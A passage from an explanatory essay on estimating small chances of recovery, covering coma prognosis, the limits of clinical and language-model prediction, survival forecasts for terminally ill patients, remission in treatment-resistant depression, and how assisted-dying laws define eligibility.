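The change also makes the polls behind Shalowitz and colleagues' 1% rule less useful, because few families will face the hopeless coma those polls described. For the same reason, a probability-minimising rule could oppose stopping treatment throughout the years a patient spends in a chronic vegetative state.

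### Awareness that an examination misses

A patient who does not respond may still be aware. Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They asked patients to perform mental tasks and used brain scans or EEG to look for signs that they were doing so. Of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed such signs of brain activity. Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

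The 25% figure does not apply to everyone in Joseph's position. The patients were a convenience sample with a median age of about 38. Half had traumatic injuries, and half had been injured at least eight months earlier. Hidden responses were more common in patients who were younger, had traumatic injuries or had been injured longer ago. Joseph is 54 and had a cardiac arrest five days ago. Some of the 241 patients showed other slight signs of consciousness, so doctors would not have considered all of them unaware.

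The tests miss many people who are aware. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the study, notes that the tests detected a response in only 38% of the patients who could visibly follow commands. Suppose Joseph had a 25% chance of being aware and the test misses 62% of aware patients. If it never gave a false alarm, a negative result would lower his chance only to about 17%.

A positive result can help predict recovery. In 2019 Jan Claassen and colleagues reported on EEG tests of 104 unresponsive patients, done a few days after various acute brain injuries, which found hidden responses in 16. A year later, seven of those 16 (44%) could manage alone for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 others whose outcomes were known (14%). The groups were small, but a difference that large could move a patient's chance of recovery across their break-even probability.

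A patient can be aware without recovering, and awareness does not always favour continuing treatment. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on experience and suffering in these patients, considers what life may be like for someone who can understand speech but cannot move or answer. In the expected-value model, evidence that Joseph was aware could raise *p*, his chance of recovery, which would give his brother more reason to hope. It could also raise *S*, because he might be in pain or frightened during treatment that his doctors had assumed he could not feel. They would then have more reason to treat him for pain even if he showed no sign of it.

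## Can a prediction model measure a very small chance of recovery?

Specialists with full records often disagreed about whether a patient's chance of recovery was above or below 1%. A prediction model, which calculates a patient's chances from the outcomes of earlier patients, would at least give identical patients the same estimate. Some models rank patients like Joseph well by their chance of recovery. But the studies that test these models include too few patients with very poor prospects to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and many of those patients died after doctors stopped treatment.

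### How many patients a small number needs

The rule of three requires about 300 fully treated patients with no recoveries to show that the chance of recovery is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

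These numbers are minimums. A single recovery raises the number of patients needed by more than half. Researchers must also start with a much larger group to find enough patients whose chances are very low. The last column of the table assumes that one patient in 20 belongs to the group with the lowest chances and that none of them recover.

| Limit to show | Patients needed if none recovers | Patients needed if one recovers | Total patients to collect |
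|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 46 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 60,000 |

A study of 300 patients is large enough to show that the chance of recovery is below 1%, but only if none of them recover. If the true chance is 0.5%, the probability of seeing no recoveries is only 22%, so most studies of that size would fail to show it.

Even the South Korean data, from hospitals that rarely withdraw life support, don't quite show that the chance of recovery is below 1%. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* reports that none of the 281 patients with neither pupil nor blink reflexes at least three days after their cardiac arrest had a good outcome. With that many patients, the upper limit on the chance of recovery is about 1.1%.

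### Why overall scores say little about the lowest chances

Researchers usually summarise a model's performance with scores that cover all patients. One of the most common is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher chance of recovery to a randomly chosen patient who recovers than to one who does not. The AUC measures only how the model ranks patients, so dividing every predicted chance by ten would leave it unchanged, even though Joseph's 1% would become 0.1%. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* argues that the AUC has little relevance when a hospital will act at one fixed threshold, because it combines results from every possible threshold.

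The Brier score does use the predicted probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better. Suppose a model gives some patients a 0.1% chance when their true chance is 2%. This adds (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004, to their average score. If they make up one patient in 20, the overall score rises by about 0.00002, which is too small to notice even though the model's predictions for these patients are too low by a factor of 20.

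Average calibration has the same weakness. Zheng et al. (2022) report a calibration error of 0.04 for a model that uses brain recordings after cardiac arrest. That is good across all patients, but an error of four percentage points is four times as large as a 1% chance of recovery.

### How a withdrawal decision becomes a forecast

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 past patients had the same pattern on their brain recordings, and 50 of them would have recovered with full treatment. Their doctors thought the pattern was hopeless and withdrew life support from 900 of them, more or less at random. All 900 died. Of the 100 whose treatment continued, five recovered. The hospital's records therefore show five recoveries in 1,000 patients.

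A developer trains a model to predict the recorded outcome. It gives the next patient with this pattern a 0.5% chance of recovery, one-tenth of the true chance with full treatment. The 0.5% is the recovery rate when doctors usually stop treatment, but Joseph's brother needs to know the rate when they continue. The developer's test doesn't reveal this problem because it uses other patients from the same hospital, where doctors make the same decisions. About 0.5% of those with the pattern recovered, so the model appears perfectly calibrated.

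Once the hospital starts using the model, doctors see the 0.5% estimate and stop treating the remaining patients too. Nobody with the pattern recovers, and a model retrained on the new records predicts a chance close to zero. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) describes this cycle, in which people and models reinforce each other. The paper adds that an incorrect prediction can start a self-fulfilling prophecy where none existed. Correcting for past decisions is difficult because hospital data leave out many actions that affect whether a patient lives.

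A partial remedy is to treat a patient's outcome as unknown from the moment treatment is withdrawn. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues did this in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (2023), using data on 1,254 comatose patients, 29% of whom woke. They compared the result with a model that counted every patient who died after withdrawal as unable to wake. That model predicted systematically lower chances of waking for the patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn.

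In the imaginary hospital, the remedy would leave only the 100 fully treated patients and give the correct answer of 5%. It works only if those patients resemble the other 900 in every way that affects recovery. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from the patients with the worst scans, and the model had no access to the scans, 5% would be too optimistic for the 900. The estimate is also less precise with only 100 patients, since five recoveries are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and acknowledges that this leaves a model with less to learn from.

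### Accurate models that do harm

A model can also do harm when its original forecasts are correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only the patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help. Those patients die sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups and improves the model's AUC.

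Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simplified case in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Suppose a model correctly gives patients like Joseph a 5% chance of recovery with full treatment, and the hospital responds by no longer treating them. None of them recovers, so the 5% now looks too high. A developer who updated the model to fit the new records would change the correct forecast to zero.

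They therefore recommend randomised trials that compare what happens to patients when caregivers have access to the model and when they do not. Such a trial could detect a large harm, but probably not a small one. Researchers would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 29% to 28% in the share of patients who wake.

### Models that read brain recordings

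*Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed using EEGs from 731 patients after cardiac arrest and tested on another 500. With a false positive rate of no more than 1%, the model identified 62% of the patients who did not wake (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%). About a quarter of patients in the dataset woke. If the same was true of the test group, roughly 125 of its patients woke, and the 1% limit allowed the model to be wrong about only one of them. One mistake in 125 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of more than 4%.

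Zhou and colleagues also show how easily a developer can overestimate a model. When they used recordings from the same patients in both stages of training, the model seemed to identify more than 80% of poor outcomes at the same false positive rate, but it identified 32% in new patients. In the corrected version, they still counted everyone who did not wake as a poor outcome, including anyone who died after withdrawal of life support.

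*DeepCRI* (2026) describes a system that reads the EEG continuously for the first 36 hours and predicts an outcome only when the evidence is strong and sustained. Its developers built it with data from 522 patients. Judging by the published rates, in a first test on 219 others it predicted a poor outcome for 52 patients, none of whom did well, so the upper limit on their chance of a good outcome is about 6%. In an external test on 167 patients, it predicted a poor outcome for 40, and one of them did well. Electrical noise from muscles contributed to that error. One in 40 is 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1% to about 13%, which includes almost every threshold doctors have proposed for futility.

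### Hospital mortality models

Models that predict death in hospital can use data from far more patients. *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings* (Chen, Justice and Allen, 2025) used data from 6,405 cardiac arrests around the time of surgery and reports an AUC of 0.80 for death, with good overall calibration.

A well-calibrated model can lose its calibration when used in different hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested a model for intensive care patients on records from outside the hospital that supplied its training data. The raw predictions had a Brier score of 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the average risk. Recalibration, which adjusts predictions to fit observed outcomes, improved the score to 0.088. An established intensive care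 score, APACHE IVa, scored 0.097 on the 48,184 patients with complete data.

The recalibrated predictions were still too extreme. Their calibration slope, which is ideally 1, was at least 0.90 on data from the original source but only 0.72 elsewhere. A slope below 1 means that low predictions are too low and high predictions are too high. If the slope of 0.72 held for even the lowest predictions, and predictions of 50% were correct, then patients with a predicted survival chance of 0.1% would have an actual chance of about 0.7%.

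### Language models

Margaret or Joseph's brother could ask a chatbot for the odds. Language models can rank patients by risk fairly well without special training. According to *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, ChatGPT-4 achieved an AUC of 0.85 for predicting death in hospital after cardiac arrest, similar to traditional scoring systems. The probabilities these models give are much less reliable, and in recent tests their estimates of the risk of death were far too high. In one test reported by *MedJev* (2026), a medical model predicted an average 31.2% risk of death in hospital, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Recalibrating the model on one dataset did not always improve its predictions on another.

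In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom died in hospital. The model was given 18 facts about each patient. At a cut-off of 50%, it wrongly predicted death for 44% of the survivors. This rose to 62% when the prompt included examples of patients, all of whom had died.

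The wording of the question also affects the prediction. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on 5,666 records of cancer patients leaving hospital. About 16% of the patients died within 90 days. Averaged over 11 cancers, the model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording and 36% with another. When the prompt included five earlier patients and their outcomes, the figure fell to 18%, close to the true rate, but the model became worse at ranking patients by risk. It predicted death more often when more of the example patients had died. For pancreatic cancer, which Margaret has, the most pessimistic wording gave the right answer only 29% of the time.

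*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) found that a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to specialised software. In one American hospital network, its average error for pancreatic cancer was 2.9 years, compared with 2.8 for a model trained on such patients. But its predicted survival curves failed a calibration test in at least eight of ten patient groups. It also tended to underestimate long-term survival, so it may be least reliable about the unusually good outcomes that a patient with a small chance of recovery hopes for. Its answers barely changed when the researchers repeated the test, so asking again would not reveal the problem.

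### Unfamiliar patients and new treatments

Most models produce a number for any patient, including one who resembles nobody in the training data. Even a simple sign can predict different outcomes in different hospitals. None of the Korean patients with absent reflexes did well, but in the German study by Goetze and colleagues, five of the 24 patients with absent reflexes in the first week did. The German researchers suggest that testing reflexes by hand, without a measuring device, may have contributed to the errors. A model trained on the Korean patients could have given those five people almost no chance of doing well.

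Training data also reflect past treatments. Suppose patients like Joseph had a 0.5% chance of recovery for nine years, and a new treatment raised it to 2% in the tenth. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from each year would predict about 0.65%. De-Arteaga and Elmer warn that a decision that was once correct can become a self-fulfilling prophecy as medicine improves. If doctors withhold the new treatment from patients with low predicted chances, the records will contain no evidence that it could have helped them.

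### What would make an estimate usable

Along with an estimate of 1%, Joseph's brother needs to know how many similar patients it is based on and its upper limit. If none of 100 similar patients recovered, the upper limit is 3%.

The best estimate and the upper limit have different uses. If Joseph's break-even probability is 2%, the best estimate of 1% favours stopping, but using the upper limit of 3% in the expected-value formula would favour continuing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in such calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. The upper limit still helps show whether more evidence could change the decision. Here it could, so another test or a short trial of treatment might be worthwhile.

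The comparison patients should come from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. If there are too few of them, the model should abstain, as DeepCRI did for 18% of patients in its first test and 40% in its external test. Developers need to check how abstention works for the patients whom a mistake would harm most. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, applied a method that lets GPT-4o's answer include both death and survival when the model is unsure. The answer was supposed to include the true outcome 90% of the time, and overall it did. But it included death for 99.7% of the patients who died, and survival for only 81.1% of those who survived.

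The number of patients needed depends on the decision. If Joseph would want to stop treatment when his chance of recovery is below 10%, data from about 30 fully treated patients, none of whom recovered, could be enough. If his threshold were 1%, a model based on only those 30 patients should abstain. Under a probability-minimising rule, no number of patients would be enough.

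## How accurate is prognosis in people who ask for assisted dying?

Margaret's doctors expect her to die within a few months. Laws that allow assisted dying only for terminally ill people depend on forecasts like this. Doctors often get the timing wrong, but a patient who outlives the forecast usually still has the disease. Some countries also allow assisted dying for people whose suffering comes from psychiatric illness and who may have decades to live. The main uncertainty for them is whether they will recover. Many people with severe, long-lasting depression improve, and nobody can reliably identify those who will not.

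### How long dying patients live

In 2000 Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont published a study of doctors who had referred dying patients to hospices. UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) reports that the doctors' predictions were on average 5.3 times as long as actual survival, and that only 20% were accurate. Patients who died within days probably account for much of that average, because predicting two months for someone who lives three days is a 20-fold error. The median prediction for the 468 patients was 77 days, but their median survival was 24 days.

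Doctors in other studies were also too optimistic, though usually by less. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies with more than 12,000 predictions. When doctors, nurses and other staff named a length of time, their median prediction was too long in 13 comparisons and too short in five. The largest overestimate was 93 days. When they chose from a list, such as "days", "weeks" or "months", they were right 23% to 78% of the time, depending on the study. No profession was consistently more accurate.

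Newer studies show much the same pattern. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in which 35% of predictions were accurate to within about a third of the actual survival time, 45% were too long and 20% were too short. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 people with incurable cancer, doctors and nurses had the easier task of jointly predicting whether each patient would live for days, weeks, or months or longer. They were right 61.9% of the time.

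If Margaret's doctors tell her she has three months, she is therefore more likely to die sooner than that than to live much longer. If an adviser urged her to wait a month, the wait might take up more of her remaining life than the adviser expected.

A range can be more reliable than a single figure. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) in effect asked cancer specialists to imagine 100 patients like each of their own and estimate how long the shortest-lived 10, the middle patient and the longest-lived 10 would survive. For 102 patients with incurable cancer, the estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than the time estimated for the shortest-lived 10. Margaret could learn from such a range how likely she was to live much longer than expected, which she could not learn from "a few months".

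### Cancer, organ failure and dementia

Predictions of "months" are much less reliable for some diseases than for others. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with survival for 98,187 people on a London register used to coordinate their care. It defines "months" as at least 60 days but less than a year. The table shows what happened to patients with that prediction.

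| Main illness | Died within 60 days | Lived 60 days to a year | Lived over a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Respiratory disease | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| Heart disease | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| Dementia or frailty | 21% | 25% | 54% |

The last column gives upper limits. The study's totals add up only if the researchers counted everyone still alive when they collected the data as having lived over a year, including people who had joined the register about four months earlier. This probably also exaggerates the differences between diseases, because 62% of the heart patients were still alive then, compared with 22% of the cancer patients.

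Even so, a six-month prognosis is probably weaker evidence for someone with heart failure than for Margaret. Failing hearts and lungs tend to cause sudden crises, and it is hard to predict which one will be fatal.

Doctors sometimes use a looser test, asking whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* reports that, across many studies, only about 37% of patients whose doctors would not have been surprised died within the year. The question helps doctors decide who should be offered early palliative care, since offering it to too many people does little harm, but it would be a very poor way to decide who is terminally ill under an assisted-dying law.

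### How many people outlive six months?

Oregon allows doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to people they expect to die within six months. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 24 of the 400 people who died from taking the drugs in 2025 (6%) had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription. The total since 1998 is 172 of 3,691 (4.7%). One person died nearly seven years (2,529 days) after first asking for the drugs.

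These percentages are minimums. The median time between the first request and death in 2025 was 24 days, and when someone takes a lethal drug after 24 days, we can't know whether they would have lived another year. The percentages also leave out about a third of the 5,520 people who have received prescriptions since the law began, because they are not known to have died from taking the drugs. Anyone who never took the drugs and lived for years would be in that group.

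The Washington State Department of Health's *2024 Death with Dignity* (2025) reports that 88 of 581 people who received lethal drugs (15%) died more than 120 days after their first request, while 31% died within two weeks. Some of them died without taking the drugs. The report gives no figure for survival beyond six months. American hospices, which also generally admit people expected to live six months or less, discharge some patients alive because their condition has stabilised.

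None of these figures measures recovery. The extra time may be very valuable, and it matters to anyone deciding when to die, but an adviser that told Margaret that Oregon's 4.7% was her chance of recovery would badly mislead her.

### Wrong diagnoses, new drugs and changes of mind

Margaret could recover if her diagnosis were wrong. Official records cannot show how often people who die with assistance were misdiagnosed. Oregon's deputy state health officer told the Irish parliament that the state does not investigate how doctors reached a patient's diagnosis or prognosis (Jeanne, 2023). If a doctor mistook a treatable tumour for an incurable one, the death would look like any other in the statistics. So the absence of reported mistakes is no evidence that mistakes are rare, and the rule of three does not apply to these statistics.

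A new drug can also turn a correct prognosis into a wrong one. Until about 2011, most people whose melanoma had spread to other organs died within a year or so. In a later trial of two immunotherapy drugs given together, about half the patients were alive after five years. Oregon's records include 72 people with melanoma or another skin cancer who died under its assisted dying law, but do not show which of them had access to these drugs or had already tried them. Margaret's oncologist can check whether any treatment offers a similar benefit for her tumour and whether she is well enough to have it.

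A patient's wish to die may also change while her disease stays the same. In *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026), Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist who has worked with dying patients for decades, describes a study of 92 people with terminal cancer. Of those with major depression, 47% had a strong desire for an earlier death, compared with 12% of the others. Wilson Jones also reports that many patients who at first wanted to die no longer wanted to hasten death once they received appropriate support.

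This is one doctor's experience, and patients who sought help from a psychiatrist may differ from those who apply for assisted dying. The study's figures imply that more than half of the people with a strong desire for death did not have major depression. Still, treating depression could give Margaret several weeks she would value, even if her chance of recovery did not change.

If a second pathologist has confirmed the diagnosis and every effective treatment has been tried, someone with Margaret's illness has a modest chance of living past six months and a tiny chance of recovery, though nobody has measured the chance of recovery. For people with heart or lung failure, doctors should be much less confident about when the patient will die, and a transplant or a new device occasionally makes a real recovery possible.

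### What "irremediable" would have to mean

Dutch and Belgian law require doctors to conclude, with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative to assisted dying. People discussing psychiatric cases often express this by calling the illness "irremediable". The word can mean that several treatments have already failed, or that the patient would accept none of those that remain. It can also be a prediction that the patient will not get better whatever anyone does.

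The first two meanings are easier to establish than the third. *Assessing and managing patients with borderline personality disorder* describes a definition that combines them, under which a disorder can count as incurable if the clinician and patient have reviewed the options together and the patient finds the available treatments unacceptable. A patient may meet this definition and still have a good chance of recovery with a treatment they have refused. This is common. According to *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*, an overview of Dutch practice, 56% of patients who died with assistance because of psychiatric suffering had refused some kind of treatment.

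Refusing treatment may be reasonable. Someone who has lost memories after electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors use an electric current to trigger a brief seizure, may not want another course however likely it is to work. A doctor can respect that decision without claiming that the treatment would have failed. An adviser should also separate whether a refusal is reasonable from whether the treatment would work, and say "you have declined the treatments most likely to help" if that is what it means.

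The predictive meaning is very hard to satisfy. Most psychiatric illnesses are not fatal in themselves, so a 40-year-old may have four decades to recover spontaneously or benefit from a treatment not yet invented. Doctors also have few biological tests for forecasting the course of these illnesses. Dutch and Belgian experts have agreed on criteria for irremediable psychiatric suffering. However, *Irremediable Psychiatric Suffering in The Context of Medical Assistance in Dying*, which reports the criteria, calls them necessary but not sufficient and says that researchers still need to study how well they predict outcomes.

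### Remission after treatments have failed

The best evidence concerns depression. Its most quoted figure comes from STAR*D, a large American trial whose main results appeared in 2006. Patients who did not reach remission, meaning that they had few or no symptoms left, could move on to another treatment, up to a total of four. About 37% reached remission with the first treatment, followed by 31%, 14% and 13% of those who tried the second, third and fourth. The researchers combined these rates to estimate how many patients would eventually reach remission:

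1 − (0.63 × 0.69 × 0.86 × 0.87) ≈ 0.67

The 67% figure is based on the assumption that the many patients who dropped out would have done as well as those who stayed. In 2023 Ed Pigott and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data using the outcome measure and entry rules in its original plan, and put the rate at 35%. The trial's investigators rejected the reanalysis, arguing that it left out many patients who had improved.

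For someone considering assisted dying, the success rate of the last step matters more than the 67% total. By the investigators' figures, a patient who has already tried three treatments without success has about a 13% chance of success with the fourth. That is still well above the usual thresholds for futility, and it covers only one more attempt over a few months.

Longer studies have found better outcomes. Nicolini, Jardas and colleagues (2023), in *Irremediability in psychiatric euthanasia*, reviewed research on treatment-resistant depression and found four studies that followed patients for about three years. In those studies, 60% to 69% of patients had a good outcome, ranging from partial remission to no symptoms. Many of these patients had been ill for a long time, with averages of 16 to 22 years. In one study, 69% had already had electroconvulsive therapy.

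These studies call for caution. They had only 71 to 118 patients each, all came from the same research group, and two of them followed the same people. At least some of the patients had received intensive specialist care in hospital, which many others with depression cannot get. Relapse is also common. In an earlier review of mostly shorter studies, 28% to 68% of patients relapsed or died early. Remission is not quite the same as recovery either, since a person with few symptoms may still be lonely, poor or unable to work, and may not find that life acceptable.

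"Treatment-resistant" is also a weaker label than it sounds. Nicolini and colleagues cite a review that found 155 definitions in 150 studies. About half of the definitions required at least two failed treatments. Someone can meet such a definition after two failed courses of antidepressants, without having tried psychotherapy or electroconvulsive therapy.

### Can anyone identify those who will stay ill?

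Knowing that most people in a group improve does not help much in predicting whether a particular patient will. Nicolini and colleagues found 22 studies that tried to make individual predictions. Among those involving patients who had already tried several treatments without success, most had fewer than 50 participants, and they typically tested whether one treatment would work.

Only one model used data from ordinary care and predicted outcomes as far as two years ahead. Among 804 people with depression, it correctly identified 47% of those who remained chronically ill. Nicolini and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, but that comparison is incomplete. A coin toss would identify half of the chronically ill patients but also wrongly label half of the others, so a model that wrongly labelled fewer people could be better than chance. Even so, this model missed more than half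 of the people who stayed ill for two years, so it clearly can't be relied on to predict who will stay ill for life.

Even a much better test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people with long-term depression ask to die and that 600 of them would reach remission within three years. Suppose also that a test correctly labels 80% of the other 400 as irremediable and wrongly labels 20% of the 600. It would label 440 people irremediable, and 120 of them, or 27%, would have reached remission. For that share to fall to 1%, the test's false positive rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.5%, far below that of any psychiatric test.

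Doctors nevertheless often express certainty. *Assisted death in eating disorders* found that reports described the illness as irremediable, incurable or untreatable in 95% of the cases reviewed, and nearly half included the phrase "Healing was no longer possible." According to the review, doctors' reasons often conflicted with research on eating disorders, for example when they treated a long illness as a sign that recovery was unlikely. The review also cites evidence that doctors' prognoses tend to be too pessimistic. Doctors usually make the opposite error with dying patients, overestimating how long they will live.

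### What happened to people who asked and did not die

In 2015 the Belgian psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and colleagues reported on 100 psychiatric patients who had asked for euthanasia. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests, and 35 of those patients died by euthanasia. Eight of the other 13 postponed or cancelled it because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. These eight cases show that a wish to die can ease even after doctors have agreed that the patient qualifies for euthanasia, but they do not show that the patients' illnesses improved.

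Much larger numbers come from the Netherlands, where a specialist centre in The Hague handles most psychiatric requests. *Patients requesting and receiving euthanasia for psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands* (Kammeraat, van Rooijen and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 1,122 people who applied between 2012 and 2018.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre refused because treatment options remained | 653 | 58% |
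| Patient withdrew the request | 249 | 22% |
| Centre granted the request | 154 | 14% |
| Patient died by suicide | 41 | 4% |
| Patient died of other causes | 25 | 2% |

Of the 249 who withdrew, 84 said they no longer wanted to die and 82 had decided to continue with therapy. Another 21 gave up because the process took too long; a full assessment took two years on average. One person changed their mind just before the planned date.

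Younger applicants withdrew more often. *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) covers 397 applications from people under 24. Applicants withdrew 47% of these, and doctors refused 45%. About 3% ended in an assisted death and 4% in suicide during the application process.

Some Dutch child psychiatrists have since argued that euthanasia is usually inappropriate until at least young adulthood, partly because the brain is still developing and treatments that fail today may work later (Dutch News, *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s*, 2026). They call this approach "not now" and want doctors to keep discussing the wish to die in the meantime. The argument is strongest for the young, who have the most time for something to change. But future treatments might help a 50-year-old too, so without some limit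 the same reasoning would justify waiting indefinitely.

Refusing a request does not guarantee that the patient will live. *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in patients suffering from psychiatric disorders* asked Dutch psychiatrists what had happened to patients they refused. Of 64 patients, 44 were still alive, ten had died by suicide and two had died by euthanasia elsewhere. The psychiatrists did not know what had happened to five. With so few cases, the true suicide rate could be from about 8% to 27%. An adviser that refused every psychiatric request to prevent death would therefore be wrong to count each refusal as a life saved, particularly if it offered the person no other help.

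### Why refused requests are an imperfect guide

Outcomes among the people the Dutch centre refused are a poor guide to how many of the 154 people whose requests it granted would have recovered. The centre refused people because it thought treatment could still help them, so if its doctors' judgement was any good, the refused group should have had better prospects. The people whose requests it granted were also older, with an average age of 58 compared with 49 for those it refused or who withdrew, and 73% of them had been in psychiatric treatment for more than ten years.

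People who withdrew their requests are an even less representative comparison group, because many withdrew after starting to feel better or finding a treatment they wanted to try. The decision on a request may also affect the outcome. Being taken seriously seems to have helped some patients, including Thienpont's eight, while a refusal might leave others more hopeless.

The evidence also has a more basic gap. Beekman (2025), commenting on the study of young applicants, points out that nobody knows how those who withdrew or were refused got on afterwards. People still alive at the end of a study may have recovered, or may have suffered for years. When a request is granted, as when life support is withdrawn early, we can never learn whether the person would have recovered.

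So people with treatment-resistant depression, as a group, have a moderate chance of recovery, perhaps above 50% over several years. The chance is unknown for the much smaller group whose requests doctors grant. It may well be lower, but no study has shown it to be below 10%, let alone 1%. There is even less evidence about other psychiatric illnesses, and about the combinations of illnesses that three-quarters of the Dutch applicants had. An adviser could honestly tell Margaret that her chance of recovery is very small, but could not honestly tell someone with depression the same, however long they had been ill.

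## How do assisted-dying laws deal with the chance of recovery?

None of the seven assisted-dying laws in the table below sets a maximum chance of recovery. Four limit how long the patient may be expected to live. The other three depend on whether anything could still relieve the patient's suffering.

| Law | What doctors must expect or find | May the patient decline a remaining treatment? | Usual minimum wait |
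|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Death within six months | The definition does not mention treatment | 15 days |
| Illinois | Death within six months | The definition does not mention treatment | 5 days |
| New York | Death within six months, with or without treatment | Yes, but declining it does not help the patient qualify | 5 days |
| Western Australia | Death within six months (12 for neurodegenerative disease), and suffering | Yes, if the patient would not find the relief tolerable | 9 days |
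| Netherlands | Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | Yes, if doctor and patient agree it is not a reasonable alternative | None |
| Belgium | Constant, unbearable suffering from an incurable condition | Yes, on the same terms | One month if death is not near |
| Canada | A "grievous and irremediable" condition | Yes, if the patient finds it unacceptable | 90 days if death is not reasonably foreseeable |

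### A limit on expected survival

Oregon's law is the model for most others in the United States. The State of Oregon's *Chapter 127* defines a terminal disease as an incurable and irreversible one that will, "within reasonable medical judgment", cause death within six months. Two doctors must agree that the patient's disease meets this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0441* uses almost the same words. It took effect on 12 September 2026, according to *The Illinois End-of-Life Options Act*, a guide by the campaign group Compassion & Choices.

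Both statutes set a six-month limit, but neither specifies how sure doctors must be that the patient will die within it. Western Australia's law requires that the disease be expected to cause death within the period "on the balance of probabilities", which means that death within six months is more likely than not. A patient with a 45% chance of living longer would still qualify.

In the Oregon and Illinois definitions, only the words "incurable and irreversible" concern recovery. Read literally, they require a zero chance of recovery, which no record of past patients can establish. The phrase about reasonable judgment does not loosen this requirement, because it applies only to the forecast of death within six months. Doctors presumably call a disease incurable when no available treatment is known to cure it, as they do elsewhere in medicine, without estimating the probability of recovery.

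The definition in New York's law, which took effect on 5 August 2026, adds that the illness must cause death within six months "whether or not treatment is provided" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-D*). Suppose Margaret would probably live eight months with chemotherapy and four months without it. If she declined it, she would seem to qualify in Oregon, but not yet in New York if the definition is read literally. She could refuse the chemotherapy in either state.

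Whether a survival forecast assumes treatment could matter much more for some illnesses than for others. In correspondence published in 2018, an official at the Oregon Health Authority accepted that someone with diabetes who stopped taking insulin could qualify for assisted dying, even though that person might live for decades with insulin. A limit on expected survival therefore excludes people with good prospects only if the forecast assumes that they accept treatment.

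England and Wales came close to adopting a six-month limit. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have required assessments by two doctors at least seven days apart, then a panel review and, normally, a 14-day reflection period (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). The Commons passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes in 2025, but opponents in the Lords kept debating it until time ran out. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced the new version in June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September, so assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales. Mullock (2026, *Comment*) expects the debate to continue.

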